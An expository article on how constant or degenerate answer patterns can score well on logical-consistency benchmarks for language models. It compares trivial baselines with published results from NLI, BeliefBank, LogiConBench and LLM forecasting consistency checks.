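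A relabeling trick in Lozinskii's paper shows which constraints the affirmative-true model fails. The tester replaces a sentence by its negation wherever it occurs in the clauses and reverses the model's answer to it, so the model still satisfies the same clauses. Doing this for every sentence that contains "not" turns the affirmative-true model into the all-true model, and the clause rule applies. The original model therefore fails only if some clause has no part that requires accepting an affirmative sentence or rejecting a negated one. Two such clauses are "Not both (a) and (b)" and "If Pip is a bird, the model must accept 'Pip is not a fish'", the second of which the all-true model passes.

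Lozinskii also proves that, for any set of clauses that has a solution, relabelling of this kind can remove every clause made up only of unnegated sentences. Answering "false" throughout is then a solution. In terms of the original sentences, this means that some fixed list of answers will pass any test that a coherent model can pass. A tester can still choose constraints that the simple, predictable lists fail.

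One degenerate model still passes the completed test for Pip, scoring 4 of 4. It rejects every affirmative sentence and accepts every negated one, so it accepts only (d). Its answers would be correct if Pip were a stone. Like the affirmative-true model, it follows the truth tables, so catching it also takes a rule about content. This rule must require an affirmative answer, for example that Pip is an animal, a plant or something that isn't alive.

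Rules about content still need no answer key, but a tester may write a rule that is false. A plausible rule such as "Nothing is both a mammal and an egg-layer" would penalise a model for correctly answering that the platypus is both.

### Li and colleagues' two measures

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) encountered the problem of vacuous passes in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, an early study of neural networks' consistency. They worked on natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

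One of their examples has three sentences: "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". The first entails the second, and the second contradicts the third, so the first must contradict the third. They tested a model based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored about 90% on a standard test of judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. But when it judged that the first sentence of a triple entailed the second and the second contradicted the third, about 46% of the time it failed to conclude that the first contradicted the third.

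They proposed two measures of inconsistency. Let N be the number of cases in the test, where a case is a pair or triple of sentences. Let A be the number of cases in which the model's answers meet the condition of at least one constraint, and let V be the number in which they violate at least one constraint. Then:

- global violation = V / N
- conditional violation = V / A

A constraint with a complicated condition seldom applies, so a model can have low global violation without doing anything right. The paper also points out that a model could lower its global violation by avoiding the conditions. It adds conditional violation to address this weakness, but keeps global violation because only that measure shows how often a rule makes a difference in a given set of data.

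Their symmetry rule requires that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. The rule applies whenever the model answers "contradiction" in at least one order. Their transitivity rules concern any three sentences P, H and Z:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
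- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

The third rule is perhaps the least obvious. If P contradicted Z, then P would also contradict H, because H cannot be true without Z. But P is neutral towards H, so P cannot contradict Z.

A model that must choose one of three labels cannot accept "P entails H" and "P contradicts H" together, so the format of the task excludes the all-true model. But a model can still give every pair the same label. There are three such models, one for each label, and their scores follow directly from the formulas.

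A model that always answers "entailment" never meets the condition of the symmetry rule, so V and A are both zero and its conditional violation is 0/0, which is undefined. It always meets the condition of the first transitivity rule and accepts the conclusion. A model that always answers "contradiction" meets the condition of the symmetry rule for every pair and always obeys the rule, but it never meets the condition of any transitivity rule, because each requires at least one "entailment" or "neutral". A model that always answers "neutral" meets no condition at all, since the last two transitivity rules each require another label as well as "neutral".

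The table compares these scores with those Li and colleagues measured for BERT, averaged over three training runs. They trained it on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of labelled sentence pairs, and tested it on 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of unlabelled image captions.

| Model | Symmetry, global | Symmetry, conditional | Transitivity, global | Transitivity, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
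| Always "entailment" | 0% | 0/0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always "contradiction" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0/0 |
| Always "neutral" | 0% | 0/0 | 0% | 0/0 |
| BERT trained on both collections | 18.1% | 59.6% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| The same, after consistency training | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

All three constant models beat BERT on global violation. BERT broke the symmetry rule in 59.6% of the cases where it applied. The constant models never broke it, even though they give every pair of sentences the same output.

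### What the conditional measure catches

The last row of the table shows why the conditional measure is useful. Li and colleagues trained BERT further with a penalty for breaking the rules. In the one run for which they give full counts, the number of pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell about twelvefold, from 16,091 to 1,302. Part of this drop occurred because the model answered "contradiction" much less often, which cut the number of pairs to which the rule applied about fivefold, from 26,803 to 5,327. The rest came from a fall in the violation rate among those pairs, from 60% to 24%.

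The contrast is starker for the rule about John and the train. In the same run, global violation of this rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but conditional violation fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. When the rule applied, the model broke it almost as often as before, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from cases in which the rule had stopped applying.

The additional "neutral" answers may have been correct. The number of pairs labelled "neutral" in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425. Li and colleagues had expected a rise because they had randomly paired captions on the same topic, and such captions usually neither entail nor contradict each other. Accuracy on the labelled SNLI test pairs also barely changed, at 90.2% compared with 90.3% for a version of BERT that had the same amount of extra training without the penalty. But Li and colleagues warned that without labelled examples in training,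 the penalties could push every answer to "neutral", and concluded that some labelled examples are necessary.

In their framework, a labelled example is a constraint. Its condition is always true and its conclusion is the correct label, so no model can satisfy it vacuously. It serves the same purpose as the fixed answers in the second version of Schaefer's theorem. The model that always answers "neutral" violates this constraint on every pair labelled "entailment" or "contradiction".

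Without such examples, the conditional measure exposes the always-neutral model only if the tester notices that A is zero. A program that reports 0/0 as 0% would give the model a perfect score. A model could also get a perfect score by answering "contradiction" for one pair of sentences, in both orders, and "neutral" for everything else. Its conditional violation of the symmetry rule would be 0/1, which is a valid 0%. A conditional score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many cases it is based on.

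Reporting the number of applicable cases does not expose the always-contradiction model's trivial pass. This model meets the symmetry rule's condition in all 100,000 pairs and never breaks the rule, so its 0% violation rate is based on every pair in the test. If the tester pooled the symmetry and transitivity rules, the always-entailment model would also have a perfect score based on many applicable cases, and only the always-neutral model would still have a score of 0/0.

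On the two original rules for Pip, the all-false model likewise scores 0/0 and the all-true model gets a perfect score. Conditional scoring, which Kassner and colleagues later adopted for BeliefBank, therefore exposes the all-false model's vacuous passes but not the all-true model's trivial ones. To reject the all-true model, the tester still needs a clause containing only negated sentences.

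## How degenerate answers score on published benchmarks

BeliefBank, the source of the if-then rules in the test for Pip, does contain such clauses. Kassner and colleagues treated neighbouring categories in a taxonomy, such as dogs and birds, as mutually exclusive, and wrote each exclusion as two rules. A model that answers "true" to "X is a dog" must answer "false" to "X is a bird", and vice versa. The all-true model breaks all these rules.

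BeliefBank has 776 rules of this kind and 1,836 forward implications. All 2,612 apply to the all-true model, because it accepts every condition. It satisfies every implication and breaks every exclusion. If each rule counts once, its score is:

consistency = 1 − 776 / 2,612 = 70.3%

The all-false model accepts no condition, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. Kassner and colleagues don't report this result, but it follows from their formula. Macaw, the model they tested, scored 72.5%, about two points more than a model that ignores the questions would. The comparison is rough because they applied the rules to 85 animals and plants and may not have asked about both halves of every rule for each one.

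The 70.3% also depends on how the rules are counted. If each pair of exclusive categories counted as one rule instead of two, the all-true model would break 388 of 2,224 rules and score 82.6% with the same answers.

### What the F1 score adds

Kassner and colleagues also measured accuracy on their labelled facts, using a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of a model's "true" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true facts that the model accepts:

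F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark uses F1 because false facts clearly outnumber true ones in its data. A model that labels every fact false would get more than half the answers right, but its recall and F1 are both zero. A model that labels every fact true has perfect recall, but its precision equals the share of facts that are true, which is below one half, so its F1 is below 67%.

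Macaw's F1 was 69.3%, with a recall of about 98% and a precision of about 54%. For every 100 true facts in the test, it accepted about 98, along with roughly 83 false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom". Macaw leaned heavily towards "true", but it must have rejected some false facts, since the test had more false facts than true ones.

F1 can also detect a degenerate model that the rules cannot. Suppose a model answered every question as if it were about an eagle. It would say that a poodle is a bird, has wings and is not a fish. These answers don't contradict each other, so the model's consistency would be at or near 100%, and only a comparison with the labelled facts would reveal the errors.

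This check mattered for the second half of the project, in which Kassner and colleagues used a solver to change Macaw's answers. The solver looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, counting one penalty for each broken rule and another for each of Macaw's answers it overturned. To discourage what they called "the trivial solution that everything is false", they added weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", which listed all the animals that have tails.

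The backward rules exclude the all-false solution only when combined with the penalty for overturning Macaw's answers, because that solution satisfies the rules vacuously. If Macaw is confident that a poodle has a tail, the penalty favours keeping that answer, and the backward rule then favours classifying the poodle as some animal with a tail.

The solver raised consistency to 96.0% and F1 to 85.8%. A solver that rejected nearly everything could also reach that consistency, but not that F1. The solver could still introduce errors. For example, Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails.

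### Rules about the parts of objects

Kassner and colleagues' formula reappears in a test of what models know about ordinary objects. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked people to sketch how the parts of 100 things, such as an egg, a tree and a flashlight, relate to one another. From the sketches they derived 11,720 labelled statements, such as "the yolk surrounds the shell" (false). They then asked two models about every possible relation between every pair of parts, and checked the answers against four kinds of rule:

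- Symmetric: if the shell is next to the membrane, the membrane is next to the shell.
- Asymmetric: if the shell surrounds the yolk, the yolk does not surround the shell.
- Inverse: the trunk is above the roots exactly when the roots are below the trunk.
- Transitive: if one part is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, the first is inside the third.

The all-true model breaks only the asymmetric rules, but does so every time. The all-false model never meets a rule's condition. The table compares them with the two real models, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022 and a larger version of Macaw.

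| Share of applicable rules broken | All-true | All-false | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0% | 0/0 | 66.4% | 30.0% |
| Asymmetric | 100% | 0/0 | 23.0% | 65.0% |
| Inverse | 0% | 0/0 | 71.1% | 33.6% |
| Transitive | 0% | 0/0 | 32.2% | 10.1% |
| Average of the four | 25% | 0/0 | 48.2% | 34.7% |

On average, the all-true model breaks fewer rules than either real model. Gu and colleagues also pooled all four kinds of rule into one rate. The all-true model would do even better on that measure, because transitive rules, which it never breaks, made up 437,746 of the 577,322 rule applications in Macaw's results.

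The clause rule explains why the two real models did worst on opposite kinds of rules. GPT-3 answered "true" to only 12.6% of the statements and did worst on symmetric and inverse rules, where accepting one statement requires accepting another. Macaw answered "true" to 57.8% and did worst on asymmetric rules, where accepting one statement requires rejecting another. A test with only asymmetric rules would make GPT-3 look far more consistent than Macaw, and a test without them would suggest the reverse.

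Accuracy is less useful here than F1 was in BeliefBank, because 6,894 of the 11,720 labelled statements are true. A model that labels every statement true gets 58.8% of them right, compared with 53.8% for GPT-3 and 59.5% for Macaw. Gu and colleagues reported that the models barely matched the score for always giving the more common answer. They too then used a solver, which removed every violation and raised accuracy to 70.3% for GPT-3 and 79.3% for Macaw, both above the 58.8% that a constant answer can reach.

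### Scoring "and", "or" and "not" separately

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple statements such as "Thomas Mann won the Nobel Prize in Literature". They usually gave the model a list of related facts to consult, then asked whether a statement was correct. They scored consistency by applying the truth tables for "not", "and" and "or" to the model's own answers.

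The all-true and all-false models both score 100% on "and" and "or" but 0% on "not", because each gives a statement and its parts the same answer. Ghosh and colleagues averaged 21 scores from three models and three databases, 12 for "and" or "or" and nine for "not". Either constant model would average 57% on the same list. The real models averaged 74%, and 88% after further training.

Everything therefore depends on the score for "not", which does not quite measure negation. Ghosh and colleagues created their negations by replacing part of a true fact to make a false one, rather than by inserting the word "not". Their "negation" of "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam" names Sorkh Qaleh as the capital instead. A model that knows nothing about Vietnam could reject both statements without contradicting itself.

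A model can also accept both statements without contradicting itself. In one of their examples, a small Llama 2 model accepted that the Golden Globe for best director had gone to *Born on the Fourth of July* and that it had gone to *Chamada a Cobrar*. They count this as inconsistent, but the award goes to a film every year, so the two statements are compatible. The model's second answer was wrong. The measure rejects both constant models, but it uses the correct answers to do so.

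Several of the real results are almost exactly what the all-true model would get. The expected accuracies in the last two columns assume that the four combinations of true and false parts are equally common among the compound statements, as the published figures suggest.

| Model and statements | Accuracy | Consistency | All-true accuracy | All-true consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, simple facts and their "negations", no facts to consult | 51% | 3% | 50% | 0% |
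| Llama 2 7B, "there exists" statements and their negations | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, "p and q" compared with "q and p" | 26% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, "p or q" | 75% | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B, "not (p or q)" compared with "not-p and not-q" | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B, "not (p and q)" compared with "not-p or not-q" | 75% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, simple facts and their "negations" | 91% | 91% | 50% | 0% |

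The first two rows would look the same for a model that always said "no", or for one that gave matching answers within each pair but varied them from pair to pair. The next four rows indicate a lean towards "yes", because the all-false model would have the opposite accuracies, 75% where the all-true model has 25%. For the two rows about Llama 2 13B, which test De Morgan's laws (the rules for moving "not" inside brackets), Ghosh and colleagues confirm that the model called both sides of each law true. They describe the result as "a consistent yet inaccurate fact-checker".

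The same model was 90% accurate on simple facts, half of them true, so it accepted most of the true ones. A model that accepts p and also accepts "not (p or q)" contradicts itself, whatever its consistency score on De Morgan's laws. After further training on labelled statements, the model's accuracy on the first law rose from 25% to 99%, while its consistency fell from 100% to 98%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by consistency alone would keep the earlier one, which said yes to everything on the De Morgan test.

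The De Morgan result from Ghosh and colleagues is a counterexample to their suggestion that consistent answers make it easier to tell whether a model is right, even without an elaborate benchmark. GPT-4o's results are much better evidence of competence, because it scored 91% on "not" and 95% on both "and" and "or", a combination no constant model can reach.

### Newer tests of entailment

Two newer benchmarks focus on models' failures to accept what follows from their other answers. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces 3,200 sets of questions and counts a failure when a model affirms premises in separate conversations but denies a conclusion that follows from them. Neither the all-true model nor the all-false model has any failures, because the first denies nothing and the second affirms no premises.

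*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* uses 1,904 questions in 493 sets. Its examples of contradiction are affirming a conditional ("if A, then B") while denying its contrapositive ("if not B, then not A"), and accepting each link in a chain while rejecting the conclusion. A model that answers "yes" to everything makes neither error. GPT-4.1 had the best result of 18 models, ahead of newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. That ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model answered "yes".

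### Items with possible and impossible labellings

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built LogiConBench to be harder than older tests, on which the best models already exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested 14 models on items that a program generates from logical formulas, and released 280,000 samples. The figures for individual models come from the manuscript submitted to the conference for review. The published abstract repeats the main totals and the best result on the hardest task, 34%.

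The program starts with simple propositions and combines them into larger formulas with "and", "or" and "not". It keeps a network of the relations between formulas, such as implication and contradiction. It then picks two to five formulas that lie close together in the network and traces a path connecting them. It follows the relations along this path to work out which assignments of true and false to the chosen formulas are possible. Finally, it rewrites some formulas in equivalent forms and turns them all into English, with randomly chosen nouns, verbs and adjectives.

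An item with three statements might look like this:

1. Pip is a bird or Pip is a fish.
2. Pip is a bird.
3. Pip is small and Pip is not a bird.

Three statements have eight possible true/false labellings. If the second is true, the first must be true and the third false, which gives one consistent labelling. If the second is false, each of the others can be true or false, which gives four more, because logic alone does not determine whether Pip is a small fish. Five labellings are therefore consistent and three are not. The all-true labelling is inconsistent because the second and third statements contradict each other.

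*LogiConBench* keeps an item only if at least one labelling is consistent and at least one is inconsistent. This non-triviality condition applies to the questions rather than the model's answers. Without it, the program could pick unrelated statements, for which every labelling would be correct.

An item can meet the condition even if all its statements can be true together. For example, "Pip is a bird" and "Pip is a bird or Pip is a fish" form a legitimate item because the first cannot be true while the second is false, but both can be true and both can be false. If a test used only items like this and asked whether each statement was true, a model that always answered "true" or always answered "false" would still pass. The benchmark avoids this problem by asking about the labellings and marking the replies against a key. A degenerate model then gives the same reply every time, and its score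 depends on the task.

### Constant replies in the three tasks

In the discriminative task, the model receives the statements and a proposed labelling, and must determine whether the labelling leads to a contradiction. Consistent and inconsistent labellings carry equal weight, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Without worked examples, GPT-5 scored between 87.5% and 90.1%, depending on the number of statements. With five statements, seven of the 14 models scored below 50%.

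A variant hides one label and asks the model to fill it in. The full labelling was consistent, so at least one of "true" and "false" must be a consistent answer each time. The scores for always answering "true" and always answering "false" therefore sum to at least 100%, and the better of the two is at least 50%. With five statements and no examples, nine of the 14 models scored below 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 37.8% and Llama 3.1 405B 15.8%, while GPT-5 scored 77.8%.

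The enumerative task requires the model to list every consistent labelling. Under the condition on items, a model that always lists all the labellings is never exactly right, because at least one is inconsistent, and a model that lists none is never right either. GPT-5 had the best exact accuracy, averaging 34% across the four item sizes when its instructions included three worked examples with reasoning. It scored 41.3% on items with two statements and 15.5% on items with five. Most of the other models almost never produced a complete and correct list for four or five statements.

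The benchmark also gives an F1 score for partly correct lists, and a model that always lists every labelling scores well on it. Two statements have four possible labellings. Each statement can be true and can be false, so at least two labellings are consistent, and the condition on items excludes cases where all four are consistent. Listing all four therefore gives perfect recall, a precision between 50% and 75%, and an F1 between 67% and 86%.

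Without examples, GPT-5 scored 75% on these items, and no other model scored above 53%. A program that always printed the same four labellings would have beaten 13 of the 14 models on F1, and possibly GPT-5 too, but its exact accuracy would have been zero. Exact accuracy is therefore the safer score for this task, although it gives no credit to a model that misses one labelling out of twenty.

In the generative task, the model receives simple propositions marked true or false, divided into two to five groups, and writes ten statements of its own for each group. A program translates the statements into formulas and checks every combination of one statement from each group. A combination counts as consistent only if all its statements are true given the original markings.

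A model cannot solve this task by always giving the same label, because the task doesn't involve labeling. But it could fill in a fixed template that is true whether or not the propositions are, such as "Either the lamp is green or it is not, and either the dog barks or it does not". Every combination of such sentences would count as consistent. The template can also meet the instructions' requirements for several logical connectives and a rich vocabulary. To reject it, the benchmark would need an extra rule that each statement must be false under some other assignment of truth values to the propositions. The benchmark already places the same kind of condition on its own items.

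Grok 4 Fast scored highest with both two groups (83.6%) and five (42.7%). Part of that drop comes from combining more statements. If a model wrote true statements 90% of the time, about 81% of combinations would be consistent with two groups and 59% with five, with no change in its ability. The groups share no propositions, so statements from different groups cannot contradict each other. A low score reflects statements that are false on the given markings, and is weak evidence of whether a model can keep track of conflicts between distant claims.

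### How close real models come to constant replies

The discriminative task allows a direct check for degenerate answers, because *LogiConBench* reports accuracy separately for consistent and inconsistent labellings. These are some of the results without worked examples.

| Model | Two statements, consistent | Two statements, inconsistent | Five statements, consistent | Five statements, inconsistent |
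|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "consistent" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.5% | 44.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.6% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 11.1% | 94.6% | 25.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| Always "contradictory" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer almost every time. Its overall accuracy of 48.75% is close to what random guessing would produce, but random guessing, unlike Haiku, would have been right about half the time on each kind of labelling.

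Haiku did not lean this way with two statements, so it was not following a fixed habit of approving everything. It may have looked for a contradiction, failed to find one and reported that there was none. Longer items make that failure more likely. The scores cannot distinguish a failed search from a fixed habit.

Other models tend to answer "inconsistent" instead. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small Microsoft model, called nearly every pair of statements contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4 did the same with most sets of five, and even GPT-5 made more mistakes on consistent labellings than on inconsistent ones. Three worked examples in the prompt, however, mostly taught OpenAI's o3-mini to answer "consistent". They raised its accuracy on consistent sets of five from 64.0% to 94.2% but left its accuracy on inconsistent sets at about 16%.

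*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measures this kind of lean in 29 models, most of them open-weight. Its 14,320 questions concern words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one, the model reads that someone named Savir will probably attend a party, and must say whether it is true that he might attend. The correct answer is "yes". The benchmark also includes a negated form of each question, such as "Is it false that ...?", which reverses the correct answer.

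Without the negated forms, a model that always said "yes" would score 73% if each template had the same number of questions, because 11 of the 15 question templates describe valid inferences. Hasan and colleagues also report a "competence floor" rather than an average. This is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance, and most systematically preferred one answer whatever the inference.

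The preferred answer differed from model to model, which is evidence against a general yes-bias. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Braun, which asked models 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. In English the models tended to answer "no", whereas people answering surveys tend to answer "yes". GPT-3's reluctance to say "true" about the parts of objects fits Braun's finding, but Macaw and the Llama 2 models leaned strongly towards "yes".

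The wording of a question can create a bias toward one answer as well as reveal one. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by as much as 64 percentage points between questions that mean the same thing but express the negation differently, such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?". They point out that a question with "not" can sound like an invitation to agree, so a model that answers "yes" may be responding to its tone.

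A model can also agree with a sentence and its negation because it ignores the word "not". Such a model may answer "yes" to both versions of one question and "no" to both versions of another, so it is not constant. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound negation.

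But adding "not" to a claim does sometimes change a model's answer. In a small experiment, Ghosh and colleagues wrote negations by hand for ordinary English claims. Gemma 2B, one of the weakest models in their study, gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation 95% of the time, although only 73% of its answers were correct.

Overall accuracy can conceal all of these patterns. Thomas (2026), in *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, makes the same criticism of yes/no reasoning tests, and lists "prior collapse", in which a model falls back on its default answer, among the failures they hide. The benchmark has 40,886 questions about systems such as those physicists use to model chaos. On questions about how a system's behaviour changes from one regime to another, even leading models' replies had almost no correlation with the correct answers (0.05, where 1 is perfect). A weak correlation does not show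 whether a model gives the same answer throughout or varies its answers without regard to the correct ones, so it still helps to report the two accuracies separately.

Evidence on recent models is thin. The models that Chen and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT model closest to the frontier in Hasan and colleagues' study was the small GPT-5.4-mini. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but a model's contradiction rate does not show which answer it favors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. GPT-5's results suggest that those models are unlikely to behave like Claude 3.5 Haiku on short logic puzzles. It is not known whether they fall back on a default answer when the puzzles get long enough, but a tester could easily find out by counting how often they answer yes.

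## Degrees of belief, constant forecasts and correction for chance

Counting "yes" answers doesn't work when a test asks for probabilities, as tests about the future usually do. Always answering "yes" or "no" corresponds to always giving a probability of 1 or 0. A forecaster can also give 0.5 every time, and will pass more consistency checks than one might expect.

### Four checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants in all. They used four checks:

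- Negation: the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, plus the probability that they won't, must equal 1.
- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower.
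- Bayes' rule: the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. Both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

The table compares two constant forecasters with the real models. The last two columns give the share of strong violations, meaning those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Always 0.5 | Always 1 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
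|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pass | Fail | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Pass | Pass | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Pass | Pass | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Pass | Pass | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A forecaster that assigns every event a probability of 1 fails the negation check, because an event and its opposite then add up to 2. One that always assigns 0.5 passes, because they add up to 1. Any constant forecaster passes the Bayes' rule check, since both sides of the equation are then the same number squared, yet GPT-4 did far worse on this check than on any other.

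Whether a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the monotonicity test depends on how the scoring program handles an undefined value, as with the 0/0 scores of the all-false model. The test asks for quantities in five different years, so this forecaster would predict that half a person will have climbed Everest by 2025, and still half a person by 2040. These answers are absurd, but they are monotonic because they never decrease. However, Fluri and colleagues scored answers by their rank correlation with the year, which is undefined when all the answers are equal.

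The constant 0.5 is a known problem outside forecasting too. Contrast-consistent search, a method used to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity, has a term in its training objective to exclude that constant.

### Ten checks and three constants

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten checks. In the table, P(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to A. Substituting the same number for every probability in a rule shows whether a constant forecast passes or fails.

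| Check | Rule | Always 0 | Always 0.5 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
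| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
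| Checks passed | | 9 | 7 | 8 |

CondCond tests the chain rule for conditional probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.5 fails because the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.5. A constant forecast of 1 passes because both sides are 1. Paleka and colleagues mention that always forecasting 50% passes Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation, but they expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. No constant passes all ten checks, because Negation allows only 0.5 and Cond allows only 0 and 1.

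A test with few kinds of check can miss constant forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores forecasts on two relations: a chain of events in which each implies the next, and a set of events of which at most one can happen. A forecaster that gave every event a probability of 0 would satisfy both. Most of the models did very well, which the paper takes as a sign of mature logical reasoning.

### How large is a violation?

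Real forecasts are never perfectly consistent, so Paleka and colleagues measure the size of each violation. Their arbitrage metric is the amount a gambler could win whatever happens if the forecaster had to offer bets at the stated probabilities. Prices move as the gambler bets, which keeps the winnings finite. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of that size or more as a failure.

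The frequentist metric starts from an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. Sampling error alone would make this forecaster break the consistency rules slightly. The metric measures a real forecaster's violation in units of that error.

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 looks more consistent on average than OpenAI's o1-mini on both metrics, although Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of the time. By the arbitrage formula, the constant forecast gives violations of 0.170 on But, 0.069 on Cond, 0.185 on CondCond and zero on the other seven checks. Its average is 0.042, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini. On the frequentist metric, the constant averages 0.17 and o1-mini about 0.25. GPT-4o-mini does better than the constant on the arbitrage metric, at 0.030.

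The constant 0.5 gets such a good average because it scores perfectly on seven of the ten checks. It does much worse on a complete check of one set of forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible next-day returns of a stock into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of all 14 events that combine them. If a forecaster says 0.5 every time, a gambler can sell it a one-dollar bet on each of the four ranges, collecting two dollars in total. Exactly one range will occur, so the gambler pays out one dollar and keeps the other, a profit of 0.25 per dollar staked. No other combination of bets earns a higher rate. The rates for the 15 real models ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so the constant 0.5 would come last.

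### A forecaster certain of one world

A complete check still cannot rule out a forecaster that is certain of one possible world. For example, someone could answer every question about 2035 from a novel set in that year, giving probability 1 to whatever happens in the novel and 0 to everything else. If the novel never contradicts itself, these forecasts pass all ten checks. The gambler also has no guaranteed profit, because he would lose every bet against them if the novel came true.

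Conditional questions cause no difficulty. If A doesn't happen in the novel, P(A) is 0, so both sides of Cond are 0 whatever the reader says about B given A. The result follows from Paleka and colleagues' definition of a check, which requires every feasible set of outcomes to satisfy it. Without this requirement, a forecaster who knew the whole future could fail.

Because the novel reader's forecasts are coherent, only a comparison with outcomes can reveal the problem. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an event counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, while the novel reader's score is the share of questions on which the novel is wrong.

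Dragonevskiy found signs of this pattern in small models. On a set of logical checks, Qwen2.5-7B had a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001, compared with 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Dragonevskiy also measured confidence on a scale from 0 for a forecast of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. The larger model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, so at least part of its apparent coherence came from being certain about nearly everything. Its answers to negated questions still allowed some profit, so it wasn't fully coherent. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as expected of a model that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't.

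### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection between coherence and accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. Whichever happens, one forecast misses by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.26. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers it to 0.25 in either case. Dragonevskiy restates the general theorem: moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score whatever happens. The theorem guarantees improvement only in the average over the whole set, so an individual forecast can still get worse.

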